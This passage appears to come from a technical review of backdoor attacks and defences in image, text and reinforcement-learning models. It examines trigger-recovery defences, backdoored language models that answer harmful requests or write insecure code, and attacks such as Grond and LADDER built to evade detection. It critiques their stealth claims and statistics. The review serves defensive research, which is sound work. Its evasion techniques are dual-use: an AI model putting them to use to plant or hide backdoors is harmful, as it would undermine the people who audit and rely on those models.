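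To repair the model, Zhou and colleagues paste the recovered patch onto two clean images per class, keep the correct labels and train for a few epochs. This weakens the link between the patch and the target class. An epoch took 0.19 seconds for the sign model and 2.5 seconds for the MobileNet face model. A faster version updates only the running averages in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. It needs no labels, and an epoch took 0.05 seconds for the sign model and 1.8 seconds for the face model.

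The search is probably the slowest part, but the paper gives no time for it. Scoring one rectangle takes eleven predictions, one with the area covered and ten with it pasted elsewhere. A full run of 100 generations would need about 44,000 predictions for one image. One run stopped after 11 generations, which would need about 5,000. That may be too slow for a car that has to read signs as it passes them.

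CETF also can't cut out a trigger that has no edges, such as a colour shift or a faint wave across the picture. Zhou and colleagues argue that such triggers are less likely to survive being photographed. They tested the repair methods on four attacks that don't use patches, and retraining all the weights reduced every attack's success rate to zero. But they generated the triggered images with each attack's own method, so the tests don't show that a defender could find those triggers.

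### A language model that proposes text triggers

A text trigger may be a rare word, a whole sentence or a style of writing, so no rectangle or pixel mask can describe it. *BadLLM-TG* uses a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to write the candidates. The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples the attacker altered. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the data and guess the target label. Poisoned examples tend to show large swings in confidence early in training, so the defender takes the commonest label among the 5% with the largest swings.
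2. Ask the language model to describe any odd pattern in the texts with that label.
3. Have it rewrite texts with other labels to include the pattern.
4. Give it the classifier's loss for the target label as feedback, let it revise its instructions, and repeat.
5. Retrain the classifier on the original texts and on rewritten copies that keep the labels they had before rewriting.

The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the method changes only the instructions in the language model's prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed. The printed formula maximises the loss for the target label, which would favour rewrites that fail to activate the backdoor. The sign is presumably a misprint, because an earlier formula in the paper minimises that loss.

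The tests covered three datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The defence cut average attack success from 93.29% to 14.29%, a drop of 79 points, although the abstract gives the drop as 76.2%. It did best on a sentence trigger in film reviews, where 0.86% of attacks still worked, and worst on a grammatical pattern in a collection of offensive posts, where 29.14% did. Removing the grammatical trigger from the film-review classifier cut its accuracy from 90.55% to 70.26%.

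The next best defence, MuScleLoRA, averaged about 28% in the published table, mostly because it failed completely on two of the twelve cases. BadLLM-TG had no complete failures, but over the other ten cases the two defences are nearly level, at 15% and 16%.

Unlike most of the attack studies, the paper measures how much the feedback helps. Removing it raised attack success on the offensive posts by only 8 points for a rare-word trigger, but by 58 for a sentence, 44 for a style and 71 for a grammatical pattern. Apparently, a language model can spot a strange word by reading the data and needs the feedback mainly for subtler triggers.

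### Training a model to state its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoored language model to propose its own trigger. After this training, the model can output its trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it, an ability they call "backdoor self-awareness".

After ordinary backdoor training, a model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger often can't state the trigger when asked what causes the misbehaviour. Adding reversed training pairs, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt, barely helped. Shen and colleagues scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. The best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another.

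They then added reinforcement learning. The model receives a request that it should refuse, along with instructions to guess the trigger, and makes eight guesses. The defender adds each guess to ten such requests, runs them through a frozen copy of the model and lets another language model judge the responses. With A as the share of forbidden responses and L as a score for brevity, the reward is

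R = (A + A · L) ÷ 2

L is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and then drops quickly towards zero. A one-token guess that works nine times out of ten gets a reward of 0.90, while an equally effective 11-token guess gets 0.79. A short guess that never works gets nothing, because L counts only in proportion to A. If the reward were the plain average of A and L, a useless single token would score 0.5. The formula also uses the attacker's preference for short, inconspicuous triggers to guide the defender's search.

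### Rewards that rarely arrive

Early in training, almost every guess earns nothing. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each guess with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one guess in a group of eight earns a reward of 0.9 and the other seven earn zero, that guess has an advantage of 2.6, and the algorithm makes it more likely. If all eight earn zero, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. If one guess in a thousand is useful, a group of eight contains a useful one 0.8% of the time, so a run with 1,000 groups would produce about eight informative groups. Each would change the model only slightly.

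Shen and colleagues call this the sparse-reward problem and address it with a replay buffer, a stored list of promising guesses. A guess enters the list if its reward exceeds 0.5 and is at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's mean. In later steps, guesses from the list replace 10% of the new ones. If the successful guesses in a group of eight earn equal rewards and the rest earn zero, the successes meet the second condition only when there are one or two of them, so the list mainly collects successes that are still rare.

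In one test without the buffer, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never converged on it, and the average reward stayed at around 0.3. With the buffer, the model converged on the correct trigger. On the five backdoors in the main experiment, the overlap score rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one repeated character, where the model recovered a shorter run of that character that also worked.

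The defenders then retrained each model to behave safely when the recovered triggers were present. The table gives attack success (%) with the original trigger. GCG uses gradients to search for trigger tokens, and BEEAR searches the model's internal representation of words.

| Backdoored behaviour | No defence | Shen and colleagues | GCG | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.39 | 4.74 | 73.87 | 18.23 |
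| Same, from harmless-looking training data | 67.26 | 5.10 | 49.37 | 41.96 |
| Ignores limits on its subject | 85.41 | 4.86 | 69.73 | 0.54 |
| Produces gibberish | 100.00 | 4.50 | 100.00 | 2.00 |
| Writes insecure code | 53.64 | 0.00 | 36.36 | 48.18 |

BEEAR removed two of the backdoors more thoroughly but badly damaged the models. On a test of whether a model answers harmless requests properly, the subject-limited model's score fell from 69.6 to 10.8. Shen and colleagues' method also lowered scores on this test, by 10 points for the same model and 16 for the one trained on harmless-looking data.

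They also used the recovered triggers to screen incoming prompts, with 89% to 100% accuracy. ONION, the perplexity filter, scored about 50% on the same balanced sets, which is chance level.

To use this defence, the defender must know what misbehaviour to look for, and the reinforcement learning failed unless the model had first trained on the reversed pairs. Those pairs come from the poisoned data, so the method suits a company that fine-tunes on outsiders' data better than a user who downloads a finished model. The default settings imply about 8,000 guesses and 80,000 judged responses per model.

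Every model in the main tests had a backdoor, so the results give no false-alarm rate. A clean model could also earn rewards for natural triggers. In the coding model, the search found many phrases that led to insecure code even though no attacker had planted them.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

All three repair studies measured success by how often the original trigger still worked. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests whether that measure is enough. The paper averages the model's internal features over triggered images, subtracts the average over clean ones, and treats the difference as the direction in which the trigger moves the features. It then uses gradients to find a different small change for each image that produces the target class and moves the features in the same direction.

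They applied this search to CIFAR-10 models after two defences had repaired them. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean model. The table gives attack success as a percentage.

| Planted trigger | After BAN: original | After BAN: alternative | After NAD: original | After NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
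| Blended picture | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Different for each input | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Alternative triggers also still worked after the researchers retrained models on the exact original trigger with correct labels, which is the kind of repair that CETF performs. A defender who removes one recovered pattern can therefore reduce measured attack success to near chance while other inputs still produce the target class. Screening prompts or images for the recovered pattern can also miss those inputs.

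It is less certain that these inputs use what is left of the backdoor. Small changes optimised for a single image can often fool clean models too, and the paper doesn't report how often its search succeeds on a clean model. If the search reached the target class 81% of the time on a repaired model and 78% on a clean one, the backdoor would account for only three percentage points. The researchers do show that the feature direction matters in one backdoored model, where moving the features of clean images along it raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. But an ordinary attack that ignored this direction also reached the target class on most CIFAR-10 images in three of the four backdoored models.

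The alternative triggers also require the model's weights and a new search for every image, so they are much less convenient for an attacker than a fixed patch. Defenders should repeat the search after a repair and run it on a clean model for comparison.

### Traces in activations and parameters

A defender may not need to recover the trigger. Whatever the trigger looks like, the backdoor must be in the model's parameters, and it affects the activations, the signals that pass between layers. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 common attacks against 17 defences. They found that attacks designed to be hard to detect in images or activations still depended on a few prominent neurons, and that defences which examine or adjust the parameters could remove them.

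One such defence measures how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that responds to the same feature) can amplify a change in its input, then deletes the channels with unusually high values. It needs no images and no guess about the trigger's form.

An invisible trigger may leave clearer traces than a visible one. WaNet's slight warp evades Neural Cleanse, but triggered and clean images produce clearly different activations. Xu and colleagues conjecture that a trigger that changes few pixels must rely on more influential features to change the prediction. This fits the earlier finding that the BadNets patch blended into training more smoothly than many invisible triggers.

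Attackers can avoid leaving these traces. Xu and colleagues built an attack, Grond, that repeatedly weakens the most prominent backdoor neurons during training, which spreads the backdoor across the network. Grond outperformed all 12 earlier attacks against four pruning and five fine-tuning defences. Adding the same weakening step to the other attacks made most of them harder to remove.

But that step requires control of training. An attacker who only poisons data, as in LFBA and LADDER, can choose the trigger but not how the victim model stores it. Neither attack's search objective included a term for prominent neurons, and their published pruning tests used only Fine-Pruning, the oldest of the four pruning methods tested against Grond.

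## What the published comparisons show about stealth

The attack studies differ in what they search and what they count as stealth, so their results can't be ranked together. The first table describes the search in eight of these studies, and the second gives the evidence for stealth.

| Attack | Search method | Attacker's access | What the search chooses | Success against stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
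| GABAttack (network traffic) | Genetic algorithm | Shared model's weights, a few clients | Positions and values in a record | Weighted sum of success and lost accuracy |
| Color Backdoor (images) | Particle swarm | Training data, surrogate model | One colour shift | Hard limits on three similarity measures |
| LFBA (images) | Simulated annealing | Training data, surrogate model | A few low-frequency coefficients | Size added to the loss, plus hard limits |
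| LADDER (images) | Multi-objective evolutionary search | Training data, surrogate model | A few low-frequency coefficients | Separate scores with preferred values, plus hard limits |
| TrojLLM (text) | Reinforcement learning | Model outputs | Words of a prompt and a trigger | Accuracy first, attack success second |
| Wei and colleagues (grid robot) | Reinforcement learning | Simulator, published policy | A policy and its disturbances | Constraint on normal performance |
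| Liu and colleagues (video games) | Reinforcement learning | A place as the victim's opponent | Moments to use the trigger | Penalty for each use |
| POLAR (federated images) | Reinforcement learning | Shared model's weights, a few clients | Layers to alter | Penalty on altered layers |

| Attack | Stealth measure | Alternatives to the search | Equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABAttack | Benign accuracy | None | No comparison |
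| Color Backdoor | PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS limits, defences | Genetic algorithm, grid search, one random shift | No |
| LFBA | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, defences | No other search method | No comparison |
| LADDER | l2, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, spectra, defences | Weighted gradients, random noise, another selection rule | For the selection rule only |
| TrojLLM | Trigger length | Joint search, prompt-only search, gradient methods | No |
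| Wei and colleagues | Normal performance | None | No comparison |
| Liu and colleagues | Normal performance, trigger frequency | Random timing in training | Not reported |
| POLAR | Share of updates accepted, layers altered | Rule-based choice, every pair of layers | No |

None of the eight studies compares two different search methods using the same number of trials. LADDER runs two selection rules for the same number of rounds, but these are rules for choosing which triggers to keep between rounds.

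### Where LADDER's ratios come from

*LADDER* makes the boldest claim about stealth. Its abstract reports that its triggers are 1.12 to 196.74 times stealthier in the image than those of earlier attacks, and 8.45 times stealthier in the frequency spectrum, both measured by the average l2 norm.

The paper's own measurements suggest a different origin for the first figure. Comparing the average of eight rival attacks with LADDER's value on each dataset, then averaging the results over the five datasets, gives 1.12 for SSIM, 8.45 for l2 and about 196.7 for LPIPS. The range apparently runs from the least favourable similarity measure to the most favourable one.

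The next table breaks the l2 and LPIPS figures down by rival. Each number is the rival's value divided by LADDER's, so a number above 1 means LADDER did better.

| Rival | l2 ratio, lowest to highest dataset | l2 ratio, average | LPIPS ratio, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 1.4 to 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| WaNet | 0.7 to 6.1 | 2.5 | 138 |
| DUBA | 3.4 to 8.6 | 6.2 | 37 |
| FIBA | 5.5 to 9.8 | 6.8 | 23 |
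| BadNets | 4.8 to 11.3 | 8.7 | 21 |
| SIG | 8.8 to 14.4 | 10.7 | 230 |
| Narcissus, relabelled | 5.4 to 23.8 | 15.4 | 337 |
| Refool | 10.6 to 18.6 | 15.7 | 784 |
| All eight | 0.7 to 23.8 | 8.45 | about 197 |

LADDER improves on FTrojan, its closest rival, by a factor of 1.6 in l2. Weaker rivals raise the average improvement to 8.45. Refool and the relabelled Narcissus account for 46% of the sum of the eight ratios, although the Delft team acknowledge that Refool imitates natural reflections and doesn't try to keep the change small. Adding a ninth rival with a ratio of 50 would raise the average to about 13 without any change to LADDER's trigger. The abstract's figures apparently leave out two other attacks that the paper tests, BELT and HCB. Including them raises the l2 average to 9.2.

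The LPIPS figure, 196.74, is even more fragile. Refool accounts for half of it, and the median of the 40 ratios is only 39. Rounding also matters because LADDER's own LPIPS is so close to zero. On CIFAR-10 the table gives 0.0001, which could stand for anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015. Refool's ratio on that dataset is 697 as printed but could be anywhere from about 465 to 1,400, so the two decimal places in the overall figure aren't justified.

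### The same distance counted twice

A change has the same l2 norm in the spectrum as in the image, so an attack with a small image distance also has a small spectral distance. The figure of 8.45 for the spectrum is therefore not a separate finding.

*LADDER* reports a separate spectral measurement in an appendix. In natural photographs, low spatial frequencies are stronger than high ones, and on logarithmic scales strength falls in roughly a straight line as frequency rises. *LADDER* measured the slope of that line for 1,000 images under each attack. Clean images had an average slope of −1.892.

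| Attack | Average slope | Distance from clean images |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | −1.592 | 0.300 |
| BadNets | −1.688 | 0.204 |
| Blended picture | −1.760 | 0.132 |
| FIBA | −1.783 | 0.110 |
| FTrojan | −1.824 | 0.069 |
| LADDER | −1.824 | 0.068 |

By this measure, LADDER is about four times closer to clean images than SIG, and level with FTrojan. The Delft team propose using the slope to find poisoned images, but it would work poorly on single pictures because slopes vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.38. If slopes are normally distributed, a random LADDER image has a flatter slope than a random clean one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. LADDER and FTrojan are both hard to catch this way, so the test is no reason to prefer LADDER's searched trigger to FTrojan's hand-designed one.

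### Winning on the measure one optimises

LADDER's search minimises l2 distance, and its main comparison uses the same metric. Most of the competing attacks were not designed to minimise l2 distance, so the comparison mainly confirms that LADDER's optimiser worked.

As the mixed results of *IU* showed, a lead on PSNR, the measure its search controls, needn't carry over to SSIM or LPIPS.

A fairer test uses a measure that none of the attacks optimised. The appendices of *LADDER* report such a test against six recent defences. ASD, CBD and DBD change how the owner trains the model, while FIP, MM-BD and MOTH examine or repair it after training. The table gives the percentage of attacks on CIFAR-10 that succeeded with each defence in place. Without a defence, every attack listed succeeded more than 82% of the time.

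| Attack | l2 | ASD | CBD | DBD | FIP | MM-BD | MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 0.32 | 25.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 94.9 | 0.8 |
| WaNet | 1.94 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| DUBA | 1.96 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 98.0 | 0.4 |
| BadNets | 2.74 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| SIG | 3.03 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 82.2 | 65.8 |
| Narcissus, relabelled | 6.53 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 98.3 | 9.8 |

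A smaller trigger clearly helped against one defence, ASD, which sorts training examples into clean and suspicious ones. The Delft team suggest that LADDER's faint changes let more poisoned images pass as clean. Trigger size was a poor guide to success against the other defences. The relabelled Narcissus changes images twenty times as much as LADDER does, yet it survived MM-BD and MOTH slightly better. DBD defeated every attack in the table. The team describe MM-BD as effective against LADDER, but their table shows the attack still working 94.9% of the time.

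An eightfold improvement in l2 distance does not make an attack anywhere near eight times better at evading defences. This fits the finding that defences can remove attacks that are stealthy in the image by using the traces they leave in activations and parameters.

### Three ways to get a fainter trigger

A new attack can produce a fainter trigger than an old one for three reasons. The attacker may have chosen a better family of triggers, such as slow waves instead of patches. The search may have found a better trigger within that family. Or the attacker may have required a smaller change and accepted any resulting drop in attack success.

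Most comparisons change the type of trigger, whether it is found by search, and whether it must be small, all at once. For example, LADDER searches for a faint wave that must be small, whereas BadNets uses a patch chosen without a search or any requirement that it be small.

An experiment in the appendix of *LADDER* partly separates these sources. Some versions drop one or two of the three scores, and another searches pixels instead of frequencies. All results are for CIFAR-10, and the last column gives average attack success after image processing.

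| Version of the search | Attack success | l2 | Success after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 99.99% | 0.318 | 82.52% |
| All three scores, on pixels | 99.99% | 0.692 | 35.04% |
| No score for size | 99.85% | 3.510 | 93.84% |
| No score for low frequency | 99.99% | 0.401 | 24.94% |
| No score for attack success | 94.83% | 0.202 | 64.62% |
| Attack success only | 99.88% | 2.944 | 11.42% |

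The score for size has by far the largest effect. Without it, the trigger is eleven times larger, and its l2 norm exceeds the BadNets patch's 2.74. The search must also have used a looser hard limit for the two large triggers, because the default cap of 0.5 on each of nine coefficients keeps the l2 norm at or below 1.5.

Changing the trigger family from pixels to low frequencies accounts for a factor of 2.2 in the trigger's size and for much of its resistance to processing.

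In the fourth row, removing LADDER's score for low frequency cut success after processing from 82.52% to 24.94%. This complicates the earlier finding that the hard limit on the region, not this score, made the trigger survive processing. If the hard limit was still in force, which is unclear from the paper, the score matters more than it seemed to. The paper also gives 90.23% elsewhere for what appears to be the same average as the 82.52%.

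### Experiments that isolate the search

The fifth row best shows how much the search contributes. That version trained no surrogate model, so it had no information about whether a trigger worked. It only looked for small changes at low frequencies, near the values the attacker had specified. Its trigger still succeeded 94.83% of the time and was fainter than the one from the full search. In the team's timing test, a search of this kind took 10 seconds and the full search took 421. Using the surrogate model therefore added about five percentage points of attack success.

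The main comparison has no random low-frequency trigger of the same size as a baseline, but another appendix reports a test that comes close to one. The Delft team generated a 3 by 3 block of random noise, scaled it to three sizes and placed it in different parts of the spectrum, all without a search.

| l2 of the noise | Low frequency: success, after processing | Middle frequency: success, after processing | High frequency: success, after processing |
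|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.12%, 81.51% | 99.96%, 30.65% | 100%, 30.62% |
| 0.50 | 95.89%, 91.70% | 100%, 31.50% | 100%, 33.31% |
| 1.00 | 99.04%, 96.88% | 100%, 32.10% | 100%, 42.41% |

At middle and high frequencies, random noise works almost every time, so a search can improve only the trigger's size. Low frequencies are harder for a model to learn from. LADDER's trigger has a size of 0.318, which lies between the first two rows. Interpolating between them gives about 89% success for random noise of that size, against 99.99% for LADDER, so the search seems to add roughly eleven points. It doesn't clearly improve how well the trigger survives image processing, where the noise would score about 84%.

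These are estimates from one noise pattern, and the block covers neighbouring coefficients while LADDER may spread its changes out. The fairest comparison would also test as many random triggers as LADDER scores, which is 210. If one random trigger in fifty were as good as LADDER's final choice, 210 random draws would include at least one such trigger about 99% of the time. Based on the team's timings, that test would take around seven minutes on one graphics card.

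The team extended their comparison with weighted gradients to the frequency domain. Every weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a trigger with an l2 norm below 0.01 and attack success below 20%. They take this as further proof that attack success and stealth conflict. It could equally mean that the useful weights lie above 0.9, since every weight they tried pushed the trigger almost to zero. An attacker who saw that result would try larger weights before giving up on the method.

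In other studies, the search plays a modest role in the comparisons that isolate its effect. The colour swarm and POLAR mainly saved time compared with trying the options systematically. In Liu and colleagues' games, learned timing during training did worse than random timing, so a search can succeed at its own objective and still harm the attack.

### How attack success falls as the limit tightens

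One measurement of success and one of visibility per attack are not enough to determine whether one attack beats another. An attack with 99% success at 28 dB and one with 90% success at 34 dB may lie on the same trade-off curve, so comparing them properly requires several points for each.

*IU* is one of the few studies that publish such a curve. Its attack covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, with a different trigger for each class. A neural network generates the triggers together, using gradients from a publicly available image classifier. Each class has a 50-bit code that summarises its typical features, and the network links classes whose codes differ in fewer than a set number of bits. Linked classes get related triggers, so poisoned images for one class also help the model learn the trigger of a similar class.

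The table gives average attack success at a poisoning rate of about 0.62%, or eight images per class.

| Minimum PSNR | No links between classes | Moderate links | Many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 83.9% | 93.1% | 82.9% |
| 28 dB | 62.6% | 92.0% | 81.5% |
| 30 dB | 15.1% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 32 dB | 1.7% | 83.4% | 72.5% |
| 34 dB | 1.1% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

The attack weakens down each column as its changes become fainter. In the middle column, it loses less than two points over the first four decibels and almost eight over the next two, a drop that an attacker would miss by looking only at the loosest setting.

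The limit is the same across each row, so differences within a row come from the design of the triggers. Moderate links add nine points over no links at 26 dB and 81 points at 34 dB, so the value of a better design depends heavily on how strict the limit is. Papers on many of the image attacks report results only where nearly every trigger succeeds, and a good search and a poor one look alike there.

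The achieved PSNRs ranged from 26.4 to 34.1 dB and stayed within 0.7 dB of the required minimum at every setting. IU's loss function stops rewarding a fainter trigger once it meets that minimum, so the optimiser changes the image almost as much as it is allowed to.

The comparison with the rival attack, Univ, is less informative because Univ did not have to meet the same limit. With two poisoned images per class, IU succeeded 72.0% of the time and Univ 0.4%. With eight per class, IU succeeded 93.8% of the time and Univ, with its visible trigger, 92.9%. IU's advantage is therefore large only when the attacker can poison very few images. The abstract obscures this by pairing 91.3% success with a poisoning rate of 0.16%, whereas the tables report 91.3% at a rate of 0.62% and 72.0% at 0.16%.

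IU calls its attack undetectable at the lowest poisoning rate, where one detector had an AUROC of 0.27. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score as low as 0.27 means the detector partly separates the two kinds of input but ranks them in the wrong order. A defender who reversed the ranking would get 0.73, though they would first have to know that it was backwards.

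### Attacks that leave the image alone

The choice of stealth measure matters even more for clean-image attacks, in which the attacker changes only labels. The trigger is a feature that some pictures already contain, such as a particular background, and the attacker relabels a share of the pictures that have it.

Such an attack changes the labels but not the images, so the l2 distance is zero, the PSNR is infinite, and SSIM and LPIPS are perfect. It does lower benign accuracy, because every wrong label trains the model to misclassify an ordinary picture. Stealth here means keeping that loss small. One approach uses a generative network to search for natural features that the model can easily distinguish from those it needs for its normal task. The model then learns the backdoor from very few wrong labels, and benign accuracy falls by less than 1%.

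This attack would rank above LADDER on image distance but might rank below it on accuracy loss, since LADDER lost 0.23 points on average. A reviewer who checks labels against pictures could catch either attack.

### Optimised values against simple rules

*TooBadRL* examines whether optimisation helps in backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning. Its trigger replaces one number in the victim's observation, such as the speed of a joint. The attacker picks the most influential number, then uses gradients from the victim's policy to choose the new value. The attack therefore isn't black-box, although its threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't know the final parameters of a normal agent.

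The main score, called the balanced utility score, combines normal task performance N with attack success A:

score = 2 · N · A ÷ (N + A)

It is high only if both are high. The table compares the optimised value with a random value and with the best of five simple rules, such as using the median of the values normally observed.

| Task | Optimised value | Best simple rule | Random value |
|---|---|---|---|
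| Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum) | 0.999 | 0.893, median | 0.294 |
| BipedalWalker (walking on two legs) | 0.980 | 0.738, median | 0.199 |
| Pendulum (holding a pendulum upright) | 0.971 | 0.904, midpoint | 0.258 |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | 0.983 | 0.733, midpoint | 0.162 |

The optimised value does better in every comparison, by between 0.07 and 0.25. This is a cleaner test than most, since only the value changes. However, the random column is a weak baseline because it represents a single draw rather than the best of many. The search covers one number within a known range, so an attacker could test a hundred evenly spaced values on the same policy with very little effort. If a tenth of the range worked well, twenty random draws would include at least one such value 88% of the time.

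Other results make the size of the gain uncertain. The main comparison uses the same four tasks and the same learning algorithm, but its scores for the optimised attack are 0.014 to 0.063 lower. On the pendulum task, that difference is nearly as large as the optimised attack's lead over the best simple rule. UNIDOOR, a rival attack with a fixed, unoptimised value, also came within 0.05 of TooBadRL on seven of nine tasks, averaged over three learning algorithms. The two attacks differ in other ways, so a good reward scheme may make up for a poor value.

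In a noise test, random disturbances of up to 0.10 during the optimisation brought the score near or below 0.20 on several tasks. The median, which was not optimised, scored at least 0.70 on every task. Both results can be true only if the best values lie close to very bad ones.

The score measures stealth only by how well the victim plays without the trigger, so an extreme value would count as stealthy as long as that performance stayed high. The researchers do limit values to the range that the environment allows, and Neural Cleanse found none of the triggers. However, that defence searches for small changes to images and may be poorly suited to detecting a single altered reading.

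Changing fewer numbers is another kind of stealth, and *TooBadRL* provides some evidence about it. Changing one number gave about the same overall score as changing all of them. Changing all of them raised attack success on three of the four tasks but lowered normal performance on the same three.

### Genetic search against reinforcement learning

None of the eight attack studies compares a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning on the same trigger task. The colour study comes closest, comparing a genetic algorithm with swarm search and grid search. Other work may include a direct comparison, but the results of these eight studies don't show which method is stealthier.

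The published success rates of GABAttack and TrojLLM can't be compared directly, because the two papers used different data and victim models and gave the attacker different access.

Searching for a TrojLLM trigger would be a good way to compare genetic algorithms with reinforcement learning. A researcher could score every one-token trigger to find the best one, then count the queries each method needs to get close to that score. For longer triggers, both methods could use the same number of queries and the same reward, including a term for perplexity. Repeating each search from different random starts would show whether the difference between the methods is larger than the variation between runs of the same method.

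The better method may depend on the task. An attacker chooses a fixed trigger only once, so a policy's ability to match actions to situations doesn't help. That ability matters when the attacker must decide during a game when to act. Even then, an evolutionary search could adjust the policy's parameters directly, so the task alone doesn't determine which method is better.

### Viewers and repeated experiments

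*LADDER* reports using no human subjects and relying on measures to simulate human inspection. *IU* supports its claim that the trigger is invisible with enlarged pictures, which readers must judge for themselves.

A basic human test would be easy to run. People would see single pictures without the originals, half of them with a trigger, and judge which ones had been altered. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and about 800 independent judgements would usually be enough to distinguish a true rate of 55% from guessing. The result is fairly predictable for LADDER and FTrojan, which change brightness by only a couple of levels. The test would be more informative for a colour shift that looks like unusual lighting, or an odd word in a film review.

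Independent replication of these attacks is also hard to find. Researchers rerun older attacks as baselines, but two papers may report the same run. LFBA and LADDER, which share authors, give identical scores for FTrojan on CIFAR-10 (41.16 dB, 0.9946 and 0.0006) and identical results for BadNets after blurring and compression. These are probably the same measurements published twice. Different groups measuring the same thing sometimes got very different results, as with the BadNets patch after JPEG compression.

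*IU* reports attack success rates of 91.3%, 92.7% and 93.8% across its tables, all at a poisoning rate of 0.62% and apparently with the same settings. Given that variation, beating a rival method by half a percentage point is not evidence of a better search. The difference of a factor of two or more between pixel and low-frequency triggers is much less likely to be chance, but it comes from the attacker's choice of trigger family rather than from a better search.
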